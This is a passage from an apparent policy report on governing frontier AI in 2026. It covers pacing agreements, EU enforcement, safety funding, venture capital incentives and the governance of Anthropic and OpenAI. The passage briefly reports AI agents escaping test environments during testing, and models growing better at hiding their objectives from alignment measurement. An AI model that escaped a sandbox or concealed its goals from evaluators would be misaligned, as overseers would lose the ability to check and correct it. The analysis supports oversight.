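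In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, OpenAI had already asked for complementary national and international standards, common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. But the same document listed building an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's main goals, partly to work on alignment. Anthropic also uses its models for research, so the two companies differ mainly in how they would control the process. A fixed wait is easy to check but can end before anyone has fixed a problem, while a threshold responds to evidence that people may interpret differently. A law could combine them by setting a minimum wait and extending it until the model passes its tests.

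### Rules that governments can enforce

The European Union already has some of the powers that the White House accord lacks. Its AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Felstead notes that this improves safety practices across the industry in a coordinated way. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

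A fine of 3% of revenue would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace, or only eleven days of sales. A company that expected to gain more than that by skipping a test might accept the fine. Losing access to the European market would hurt it far more. But the act doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, and some lawyers argue that its research exemption prevents the Commission from regulating internal testing. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after agents from both companies had escaped test environments. Those cases could settle whether the act covers internal testing, where the worst incidents of 2026 happened.

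On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an international agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could reach further than any European law. It is still a proposal, and it would bind companies only if governments turned its principles into law.

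A US law has become somewhat more likely because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Trump, who has resisted new safety rules, can still veto one. Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed.

### China, incumbents, lost benefits and cheating

The most influential objection in Washington is that China will not stop. If US companies wait and Chinese companies don't, the United States could lose its lead and still face the danger. The risk depends on the size of the lead and the length of the wait. If Chinese companies are three months behind, two 14-day waits a year would set US companies back by at most about a month, but two 90-day waits could set them back by six months, twice their lead.

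Amodei proposes seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls on advanced chips, so that Chinese companies can't easily overtake during a slowdown. He also points to a US plan for an incident-reporting hotline with China. Even the signatories of the White House accord disagree on this approach, since Amodei and Nvidia's Huang have been on opposite sides over China all year. A short wait seems feasible without China. The longer wait Amodei wants written into law probably needs either Chinese participation or export controls that keep the lead from shrinking.

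The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Gan's worked example, recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and disclose "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work. Chinese leaders have their own reasons to fear losing control of AI, so an agreement could be reached without goodwill. But it would depend on inspection, and neither government has yet shown that it would let the other's inspectors into its leading companies. The group acknowledges that the politics are difficult.

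Another objection is that a slowdown would benefit the companies already in front. Karpf points out that Amodei's company was leading when he proposed slowing down, and argues that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. Hanley and Rao call the request for a competition-law exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). The danger is greatest with a private agreement, because its members could set limits that suit them and keep newcomers from catching up.

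The design of a rule affects which companies it favors. A cap on how much computing power anyone may use would tend to preserve the existing ranking of companies. A required delay only for models that advance the frontier would fall mainly on the leader and give its competitors time to catch up. A government that wanted restraint without protecting incumbents could exempt smaller developers, set the thresholds itself and make the rule expire unless lawmakers renew it.

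Delay also postpones benefits, and some people will not live to receive them. Amodei, who wants to slow down, wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Pacing leaves existing models in use, so doctors and scientists can keep applying them, but whether the delay is worthwhile also depends on the size of the risk. If advanced AI would bring steady benefits for 50 years and a catastrophe would destroy all of them, a month's delay would lose one of 600 months of benefits. It would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.17 percentage points. In Gan's scenario, a joint month of delay lowers it by about two points. His starting risk of 75% is very high, but the delay would still roughly break even if its effect were a tenth as large. This calculation treats everyone's benefits as interchangeable, but later benefits to others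 don't help a patient who needs a cure this year.

Finally, companies might cheat without anyone noticing. A frontier training run is hard to hide completely, because it uses a lot of hardware and electricity and many staff know about it. Outsiders would find it much harder to detect better training methods or the quiet use of a new model for research. Alaga and Schuett suggest letting auditors read documents, interview employees and attend meetings, and giving whistleblowers a channel for reports. Several weak checks can work well together. If evaluators had a 20% chance of noticing a continuing breach in any month, they would have a 74% chance of noticing it within six months.

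An evaluator whom the company chooses and can dismiss has a reason to stay quiet about what they notice. An agreement should therefore let evaluators report directly to a regulator or the other participants, and should stop a company from replacing evaluators without cause. It also helps to write rules about events with a date, such as the start of a training run or the first day staff use a new model for research, because an evaluator can check those in a computer log. A promise to work harder on safety is too vague to check.

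## Paying for safety work and directing venture capital

Embedded evaluators, outside audits, the tests that would trigger a joint pause and the research that would make a pause worthwhile all cost money. Companies have only a partial reason to pay for this work. Philanthropists, governments and private investors also fund it, and each group favours some kinds over others. A researcher with a project, or with an opinion about someone else's, first has to find out who could fund it.

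### Who pays, and what they leave out

Philanthropic money is the easiest to count. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by Manifund, a platform where people apply publicly for grants, lists thirteen funders. By its figures, they gave about $570 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, roughly three times as much. These totals count some money twice because some funders give through others, and several entries are estimates.

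More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organisation's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to AI safety and security at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that does rigorous alignment research. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three years.

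Relying on one funder is risky for the recipients. Resolution acknowledges in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that Coefficient will be its only funder at first, and says it hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources later. The field lost a large funder in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it, after about six months of grants. Funders can also change their minds quietly. Manifund notes that the Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but that the money seems never to have arrived and the plan is no longer on the fund's website.

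Most of the big philanthropic funders look for work on catastrophic risks, so they give less to work on everyday harms. They also have too few people to choose projects. The thirteen funders together have roughly 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, or about $13 million of expected giving per person. A funder so short of staff will prefer one grant of $10 million to a hundred grants of $100,000, even if some of the small projects are better.

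The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is second on the list, with an estimated $250 million for 2026. This figure is one of the hardest to check. The foundation names "AI resilience" as one of its three priority programmes, and in June it said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants under that programme, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. The grants it has published were largely for other purposes. For example, the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits that provide community services, arts and local journalism.

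The companies' success may also bring more money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a forecast by Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The forecast covers all causes and depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, which Anthropic has now done. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Under that pledge, a founder who owned 1% of a company worth $1.75 trillion would give away $14 billion, more than seven times what the thirteen funders expected to give in 2026.

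The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and nobody has promised how much will go to safety. There is also a conflict of interest because, as Stan points out, independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. If an evaluator's report lowered Anthropic's share price by 10%, it would also lower the value of the gifts that may pay for the next evaluation by 10%. Some funders avoid this conflict. The Astralis Foundation, which expects to give about $100 million in 2026, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

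Government money comes through many agencies, so it is harder to add up. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. That is less than a quarter of the grant to Resolution. In the United States, the AI Forge programme offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year's research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and reliability. Independent nonprofits and foreign groups can't lead those projects.

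New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* estimates that investors put about $369 million into AI safety companies in 2024, across 20 deals, and $626 million in 2025, across 25 deals. Most of the growth came from bigger deals. This is the only total for private investors, and New Market Pitch sells market reports, so it gains from interest in the market. Its *AI Safety* gives Braintrust as the strongest example. Braintrust raised $80 million in February 2026 to sell tools for monitoring AI in everyday business use, which many safety researchers would call quality control rather than safety work.

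AI companies pay for a lot of safety work through their own staff and computing power, but rarely publish a total. The amounts they give to outsiders are easier to find. In October 2026 Nvidia promised UK researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. In September Mercor, which supplies experts and data for AI training, committed $5 million to safety research and said it would not fund start-ups that sell training data.

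| Payer | Best current amount | Usually pays for | Tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | No published total | Alignment and testing of their own models before release | Harms that appear after release |
| Philanthropists | About $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | Research and new organisations aimed at catastrophic risk | Everyday harms, and small projects that staff have no time to assess |
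| Governments | More than £27 million in the UK's pooled fund; about $1.5 million for each AI Forge award | Research at universities and institutes | Groups that don't meet their rules on location or type |
| Investors | About $626 million in 2025 | Monitoring, testing and security tools that businesses buy | Anything without a paying customer |

### What companies choose to study

The papers that companies publish are the best evidence of what they leave out. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

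They then searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words linked to harm in real use, such as misinformation, medical and financial applications, addictive features, false statements and copyright. With credit for joint papers split between institutions, companies produced 67 papers on these subjects (4% of their generative AI papers) and universities produced 217 (6% of theirs). Only six company papers covered behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, and none from either group covered addiction or emotional attachment to a chatbot. The data end a month before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

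Companies did study one kind of harm after release fairly often, which was inaccuracy, including invented facts and coding errors. They published 24 papers on it, against 28 from the universities. The universities led by 53 to 8 on misinformation and by 53 to 9 on medical uses. A customer who receives wrong answers complains to the company and may leave, but a person deceived by a stranger's AI-written lies is usually not a customer. The market failure described at the start would produce this pattern.

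These figures measure what companies published, which may differ from what they studied. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and a company can examine its users' conversations without telling anyone. Strauss and colleagues regard that secrecy as part of the problem, since records of harm could help people sue. They also criticise the companies' interest in existential risk for drawing attention away from present harms. That criticism is less convincing after the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026, which happened during testing, the stage that company researchers had concentrated on. The study gives good reason for somebody other than the companies to pay for research on harms after release, but much weaker reason for the companies to move money away from alignment.

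Funding will not fill this gap unless outsiders can also see how people use the models. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give verified academics limited, privacy-protected samples of usage records, and give accredited auditors more under confidentiality agreements. They also propose legal protection for companies that share records and researchers who study them.

In November 2026 OpenAI put $2 million into a research network on AI and children, one eightieth of the grant to Resolution. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the teams keep control of their conclusions and can publish negative results. Those are good terms for any researcher who accepts company money.

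### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI made the best-known company promise to fund safety work. It announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI more capable than people, and said the team's work would receive, over four years, 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had "secured to date". OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people who knew the safety team's work. They agreed that the team never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budgets, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then moved the remaining members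 of the team, which had numbered about 25, to other work. The company did not answer Kahn's questions.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Most said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and lost his influence, but one said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. If most of the sources are right, the team's budget depended on having a powerful ally in management.

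According to one source, even the team did not know how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% of the 2023 amount in each of four years, a quarter of that (5% a year), or almost nothing until the fourth year. OpenAI later told senators that the promise covered safety work across the company, which made it even easier to keep.

The words "secured to date" mattered even more. OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had in July 2023, and AI companies have added capacity very quickly since. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every six months, as companies' capacity does in Gan's scenario, it would have grown more than a hundredfold by December 2026. OpenAI could then meet even the most generous reading of the promise, 20% in each of four years, by setting aside less than 1% of its December 2026 capacity for one year. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI may still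 be able to say it kept the promise.

To make a promise checkable, a company has to specify what will be measured, what total the share is taken from, when it will deliver and who will do the counting. It could write, "In every quarter of 2027, at least 10% of the chip-hours we use for research will go to the projects on this list, and an outside auditor will publish the share within 60 days." A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Without the list, the company could count ordinary product work as safety work. The share has to apply to current computing power so that the amount set aside for safety grows with the company.

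Promises to move staff to safety work, as Anthropic did in November, are a little easier to check because employees notice who has changed jobs. Outsiders still need to know whether the staff stay in those jobs.

### How a venture fund works

Venture investors have more influence over young companies than over Anthropic, which raised more than $80 billion from the public in a day. No venture fund could change Anthropic's plans by withholding $5 million. The young companies include those that sell safety tools and any that may become frontier companies later. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, raised $1 billion from investors that included Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia.

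A venture fund invests in start-ups with money from investors called limited partners, such as pension funds, universities and rich families. They commit a sum for about ten years and usually have no say in individual deals. The fund's managers choose the start-ups, often sit on their boards, and try to sell the fund's stakes in them before the ten years are up. The managers typically earn a yearly fee of around 2% of the fund, plus a fifth of its profits.

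Most start-ups fail, so a few big successes have to make up for the rest. In an invented example that ignores fees, a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies and hopes to turn its $100 million into $300 million. If twelve of the companies fail and seven return $60 million between them, the last one has to return $240 million. If the fund owns 10% of that company, the company has to reach a valuation of $2.4 billion.

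This arithmetic makes managers prefer risk. Suppose a start-up could grow carefully and be worth $100 million for certain, or grow as fast as possible for a 5% chance of being worth $3 billion. With a 10% share, the fund would get $10 million from the careful plan and an average of $15 million from the fast one. The founders might well prefer the careful plan, since they have only one company while the fund has stakes in twenty.

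Venture capital managers also have reason to be impatient. Tripling a fund's money in five years is a return of about 25% a year, but taking seven years lowers that to about 17%. Managers usually start raising their next fund before the current one has paid out, so they need to show limited partners that their companies' valuations are rising. A founder who spends another year on testing therefore gives the manager worse results to report.

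These habits don't stop a fund from backing a safety company if it could become very large. But investors seldom make safety a condition of funding. Adekoya (2025) reviewed published material on Sequoia, Kleiner Perkins, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz, and found that few venture firms have an explicit public policy on AI safety. The review is short and relies on public statements, so it could have missed the firms' private checks. Adekoya also reports that about 60% of Sequoia's new deals in 2023 were in AI, up from 16% a year earlier. A firm that enters a field that quickly has little time to learn which of its new companies are dangerous.

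### Can safety be a business?

In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston argues that philanthropy and regulation alone will not make the field of AI safety large enough. Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, runs the Safe AI Fund, which invests in companies that make AI safer. He therefore gains if investors and founders believe him. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but his examples need independent checking.

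He names three companies in the fund's portfolio:

- Lucid Computing uses cryptography to prove where in the world a model is running.
- The AI Underwriting Company develops insurance standards for AI agents.
- Chimera Cybersecurity defends small businesses against digital attacks as they happen.

Lucid's product is the most interesting of the three for anyone who wants rivals to slow down together. A business might buy it to show that its data never left the country, and inspectors could use the same method to check where a company runs its models. Customers would then pay to develop a tool that an international agreement needs. Chimera's product could limit the damage from attacks that use AI, but it doesn't make frontier models behave better.

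One argument for such companies is that they find out within months whether anyone will pay for their product and, if not, why, whereas a nonprofit can spend years on research that pleases its funders but that nobody uses. Successful companies can also pay for their own growth, while a nonprofit has to ask for money again every year or two. The founders and early staff of these companies may become rich enough to fund more safety work themselves. Halcyon Futures, which combines grants with venture investments, says it has helped to launch 30 organisations and companies, and that these have since raised $500 million.

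Investors in general have far more money than philanthropists, as supporters often point out, but investors in AI safety do not yet. Investors put $626 million into AI safety in 2025, only slightly more than the $570 million from the funders on Manifund's list, and those funders expected to give about three times as much in 2026.

Ralston compares AI with aviation and with cybersecurity, which he values at $300 billion a year. People fly because they trust aircraft, and businesses go online because they can buy protection. But aircraft became safe partly because governments investigated crashes and grounded planes, so aviation is at least as good an argument for regulation. Cybersecurity sells well because the buyer suffers if an attack succeeds, whereas the worst AI accidents would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing and can't jointly hire a supplier. Ralston partly agrees. He thinks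 profit is unlikely to solve misaligned AI, mass surveillance or the loss of a shared reality, and that these problems need public money and international cooperation.

Another worry is that a safety company will drift from its mission. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a profit-making arm four years later. People who had left OpenAI over safety founded Anthropic, which now leads the race they were worried about. Each step can look reasonable when a company takes it, because it needs one more customer or investor to survive. But these are only two examples, and both companies needed billions of dollars to train models. A firm that sells monitoring software needs much less, and there are few documented cases of small safety companies abandoning their missions, possibly because most are only a year or two old.

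Work that makes AI safer can also make it more powerful or easier to sell. Strauss and colleagues observe that applied alignment research helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent. A model that follows instructions is both safer and far more useful than one that doesn't. Testing has a similar effect. New Market Pitch attributes demand for tests partly to frontier companies' need to prove that their models are improving. If a start-up builds a hard new test of hacking skill, its best customers may therefore want to use it to train their models.

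Whether to form a company or apply for a grant depends mainly on who would be harmed without the product. A company can probably sell a product that protects the buyer, such as one that stops an agent from deleting its owner's files. If the product protects strangers instead, somebody has to pay on their behalf or a law has to require someone to buy it. A legal duty to hire an outside auditor, for example, would make auditing a business instead of something that depends on goodwill.

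Since October 2026, Coefficient and its main donors have by default kept no stake in the safety companies they back in AI and biosecurity, so they don't gain from the companies' success. Manifund reports that they give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, so that Coefficient's grants for AI policy don't affect its own wealth. According to the foundation, Coefficient's investments of this kind could reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, although the value of the shares is uncertain.

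### How a researcher can affect a deal

Few investors can judge a safety product themselves, so offering a technical review is the easiest way for a researcher to influence their decisions. Before starting, the researcher should write down what result would change the recommendation. They should ask to use the product rather than read about it, and test it on cases the start-up has not seen. The report should begin by disclosing any tie to the start-up or to a competitor.

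A good review often depends on asking for one missing number. Suppose a start-up says its monitor catches 99% of dangerous actions by AI agents, and one action in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million actions, the monitor would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones. If it also flagged 1% of harmless actions, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be real, and staff would soon stop reading them. The reviewer should ask for the false alarm rate before discussing the 99%.

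Philanthropists also need people with this skill. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that dozens of donors want to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, but very few advisers can find and assess projects for them. It estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would direct more than $30 million in the first year. As a job advertisement, it may exaggerate the work's importance, but Coefficient Giving also names staff time as the main limit on its impact. By mid-October, Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles, so a researcher may have more luck offering to review individual proposals.

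Investors can also pay in stages. Adekoya suggests linking funding to safety milestones but does not explain how. In a $5 million deal, for example, the start-up could receive $3 million at once and the other $2 million when an outside tester confirms that its monitor catches 95% of attacks in a hidden set and wrongly flags no more than one in 10,000 harmless actions. The researcher's job is to choose a milestone that matters for safety, that the company can achieve and that somebody else can measure.

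Milestones work best when the founders want the test result to show to customers. Otherwise, a popular start-up will take the money from an investor who sets no conditions. If missing the target would put the company out of business, the investor will be tempted to waive it rather than lose the first $3 million. A smaller penalty is more believable. The contract could delay the payment for three months while the company fixes the fault, and provide money for a second test.

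Limited partners have most influence before they commit to a fund, because they can't easily take the money back afterwards. Managers want them to return for the next fund too. An academic whose university invests in venture funds can send its investment office questions like these:

- Does the fund have a written policy on AI safety, and which deals has it turned down because of it?
- Who checks a start-up's technical claims, and does that person earn more if the deal goes ahead?
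- Which of the fund's companies train frontier models, and do they publish a safety framework?
- Does the firm pay for lobbying on AI laws, and on which side?
- If a company delayed a product for safety reasons, how would the fund report the delay to its investors?

The question about lobbying matters because Adekoya reports that Andreessen Horowitz co-founded a political committee, Leading the Future, to oppose restrictive AI laws. A university could be paying for safety research on campus while its investments enrich a firm that campaigns against safety rules. A large limited partner can ask for the answers in a side letter, a private contract with the fund that adds to the standard terms. A small one has little power alone, since a successful fund can replace it, but several universities could send the same questions. Once a company sells shares to the public, investors can also vote at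 shareholder meetings.

Safety work that no customer will pay for needs grants. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) calls for founders to take on safety problems that "no one owns". It offers from $200,000 for an early idea to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to grow. Coefficient can move quickly on proposals it likes. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

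Philanthropists can also pay for the checks that an agreement between rivals would need. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between frontier companies under independent supervision. The inspections would look for security risks such as models escaping from test environments. Companies have little reason to be the first to let a rival in. The prize gives them one, although $20 million is small compared with their revenue. The money may matter more to the outside group that would organise the inspections.

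### How much difference the money makes

An investor who puts $5 million into a safety start-up has not necessarily added $5 million to safety. Somebody else might have supplied it. Additionality is the difference a sum makes compared with what would have happened without it. If other investors would have provided the money with a probability of 80%, the expected addition is:

$5 million × (1 − 0.8) = $1 million

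The next step is to subtract any harm from faster AI development. If each dollar the start-up spends speeds up AI capabilities enough to cancel 30 cents of the safety benefit, the $1 million is worth $700,000. If each dollar spent cancelled more than a dollar of benefit, the investment would do net harm, and it would do more harm the less likely others were to provide the money.

The 80% chance that the start-up would raise the money elsewhere is the hardest number to estimate. Founders are a poor source for it because they have a reason to tell investors that the money is essential. Past rejections are better evidence. If the fund turned down ten similar start-ups and eight of them raised the money elsewhere within a year, 80% is a fair guess. If those eight lost six months in the process, the investor should also count the value of the work starting six months earlier.

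A grant often does better on this measure. If a project has no customer and only a 10% chance of another funder, a grant of $1 million adds $900,000, nearly as much as the $5 million investment. But the investor, unlike the donor, may get the money back and use it again. If the investment returns $4 million on average, it has a net cost of $1 million and adds $1 million before spillover, which makes it about equal to the grant. An investor can't simply look for deals with higher returns, because the start-ups most likely to repay the money are also the ones that other investors would have backed.

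An investment that someone else would have made anyway can still be useful if it comes with conditions. If every other investor would have paid the $5 million without asking for anything, an investor who gets the company to agree to an outside safety test has changed how it spends all of that money. A technical review has the same effect if it makes a company fix its product before the sale. Researchers can therefore have more effect through the terms of a deal than through its size.

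Donors face the same problem as investors now that philanthropy is growing so fast. A gift of $100,000 to an organisation that Coefficient would have topped up anyway mostly saves Coefficient $100,000. Small, unknown projects are a better use of the money. In 2026 a new programme called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for $1 million in grants. Reviewers endorsed 91, and the money paid for 33, at about $30,000 each.

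## Changing what companies gain from caution

Grants and investments pay for safety work, but a company that loses sales by waiting still has a reason not to wait. The invented company from the earlier example would lose $1 billion in sales if it spent another month removing a 1% chance of an accident. It would gain from waiting if courts made it pay for more than $100 billion of the damage, instead of $20 billion, or if enough customers refused to buy a model released without the tests. It might also wait if its owners let the directors count harm to other people as a loss.

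### Who can hold back a model at Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, a stated public purpose, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, gives its purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

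A director can cite that purpose when voting either to hold back a profitable model or to release it, because a useful model benefits people too. The duty therefore permits a delay but doesn't require one. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not people harmed by the model, can sue over how directors strike the balance. In a listed company, those shareholders must own shares worth at least $2 million, or 2% of the company if that is less.

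The votes matter more than the purpose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything, including the directors the trust doesn't choose |
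| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | The election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

In this structure, the trust is meant to protect the public, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. In October, four of its five seats were held by the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body, "not an AI safety body". Trustees like these can judge whether executives are being honest about a test, but they will need help judging the test itself.

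The trust's majority can also be weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board three weeks before the filing. The trust could choose four of the seven directors but had left one seat empty, so it had chosen three of the six people on the board. Amodei, the chief executive, broke ties, so he would have decided if the trust's directors had wanted to stop a release and the other three had not.

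The founders' share protects them from shareholders who dislike a delay. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that their votes would usually not affect the result. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. If most of the founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. It disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

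But the founders are equally well protected if they want to hurry. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by some of the trust's designers, explains that in the original design a supermajority of stockholders could override it, and that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. How secure the trust is therefore depends partly on how employees, who hold much of their wealth in the company's shares, would vote in a dispute.

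Rohan Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final word on whether a risk assessment, and the resulting plan to develop or release a model, are adequate. Neither the trust nor the shareholders normally decide on a release, but the board and the trust must both approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable. This exception is well chosen, because that is the argument companies in a race are most tempted to use.

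### What Anthropic tells investors about delay

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus and warned that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth. This may be the delay Amodei announced on 30 November, in which case careful readers of the prospectus already knew part of the news when the shares rose that day. Such warnings also help protect the company legally, because an investor who bought shares after reading that safety may reduce revenue will find it hard to claim later that the company concealed the risk.

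Anthropic was less willing to promise to slow down alone. According to Mowshowitz, the company told investors that it would admit embedded evaluators on its own but that other kinds of pacing had to cover the whole industry. This matches its position in June. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that the company suggested then that a slowdown might help if its peers agreed and someone could enforce it. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless its models did more of the work of improving themselves. Its leaders would find a long slowdown hard to explain after saying that.

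Five weeks after filing the prospectus, Anthropic announced a delay that no rival had agreed to match. The statement to investors therefore seems to allow pauses of weeks, but it is unclear whether it allows a pause of a year.

Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. But it does contain some unusually frank admissions. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because the models have become better at hiding their objectives. An investor who takes that seriously should want more time for testing.

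Sharma, who works on international AI standards, proposes that boards settle three things before a launch: who can order a pause, how the company would pay for it, and what happens to a manager who ignores it. The finance chief would model a 90-day delay to estimate the cost. Anthropic could easily afford one. Half its third-quarter revenue is about $8.5 billion, or roughly 6% of the cash, short-term investments and credit it had at the end of September. If its leaders refuse to pause, they are therefore more likely to fear losing their lead than running out of money.

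Researchers can define what counts as caution. Without a definition, a company can meet its duties with paperwork. In its annual Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) assesses its own progress under five headings, beginning with solving the technical problems of AI safety, and the trust adds a commentary. The foreword describes real benefits in protein design and the response to an Ebola outbreak, but a list of the releases the company held back would better show whether it ever put its public benefit purpose ahead of a sale. The list should give the number of days each release was held back and the test the model failed.

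### From capped profits to ordinary shares at OpenAI

OpenAI tried to directly limit the reward for speed. When the nonprofit created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped what investors and staff could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit, which also controlled the for-profit arm.

In late 2024 OpenAI announced plans to replace this structure. A public letter in April 2025, whose signatories included three Nobel laureates, urged the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop the change. The attorneys general negotiated conditions instead. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no caps. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors.

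The conditions gave OpenAI's foundation a stronger power over releases than Anthropic's trust has. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when the company's own rules would allow it, and OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the change took effect, so largely the same people were making decisions and checking them.

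The conditions may not be permanent either. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

### Formal power and practical power

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Gad Weiss doubts that any of these arrangements do much to protect the public. Outside directors may have the votes, but investors, partners and founders control the money, computing power and knowledge that the company needs. Even a director who cares only about the public may give way if the company would otherwise fail. Outside directors are less likely than insiders to have a conflict of interest, but they are also more likely to miss a danger because they know less about the product.

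Profit caps don't limit everything that investors gain. Companies such as Google and Microsoft often invest in AI start-ups to get early access to technology or to win customers for their other products, and a cap applies only to the profit on their shares. A cap can also make investors less patient. Suppose an investor's stake would be worth $1 billion if the company released a model now. If the company spent two more years making the model safe, the stake would have an even chance of being worth $4 billion or nothing. Without a cap, waiting is worth $2 billion on average, so the investor prefers to wait. With a cap of $1 billion, waiting is worth only $500 million on average, so the investor prefers an immediate release.

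Weiss also thinks that special company forms add little, because directors of ordinary companies can already put safety first if they can plausibly argue that it is profitable in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. Weiss is probably right about lawsuits, but a public purpose may still help in the boardroom, where a director who wants to delay a release needs a reason that colleagues will accept.

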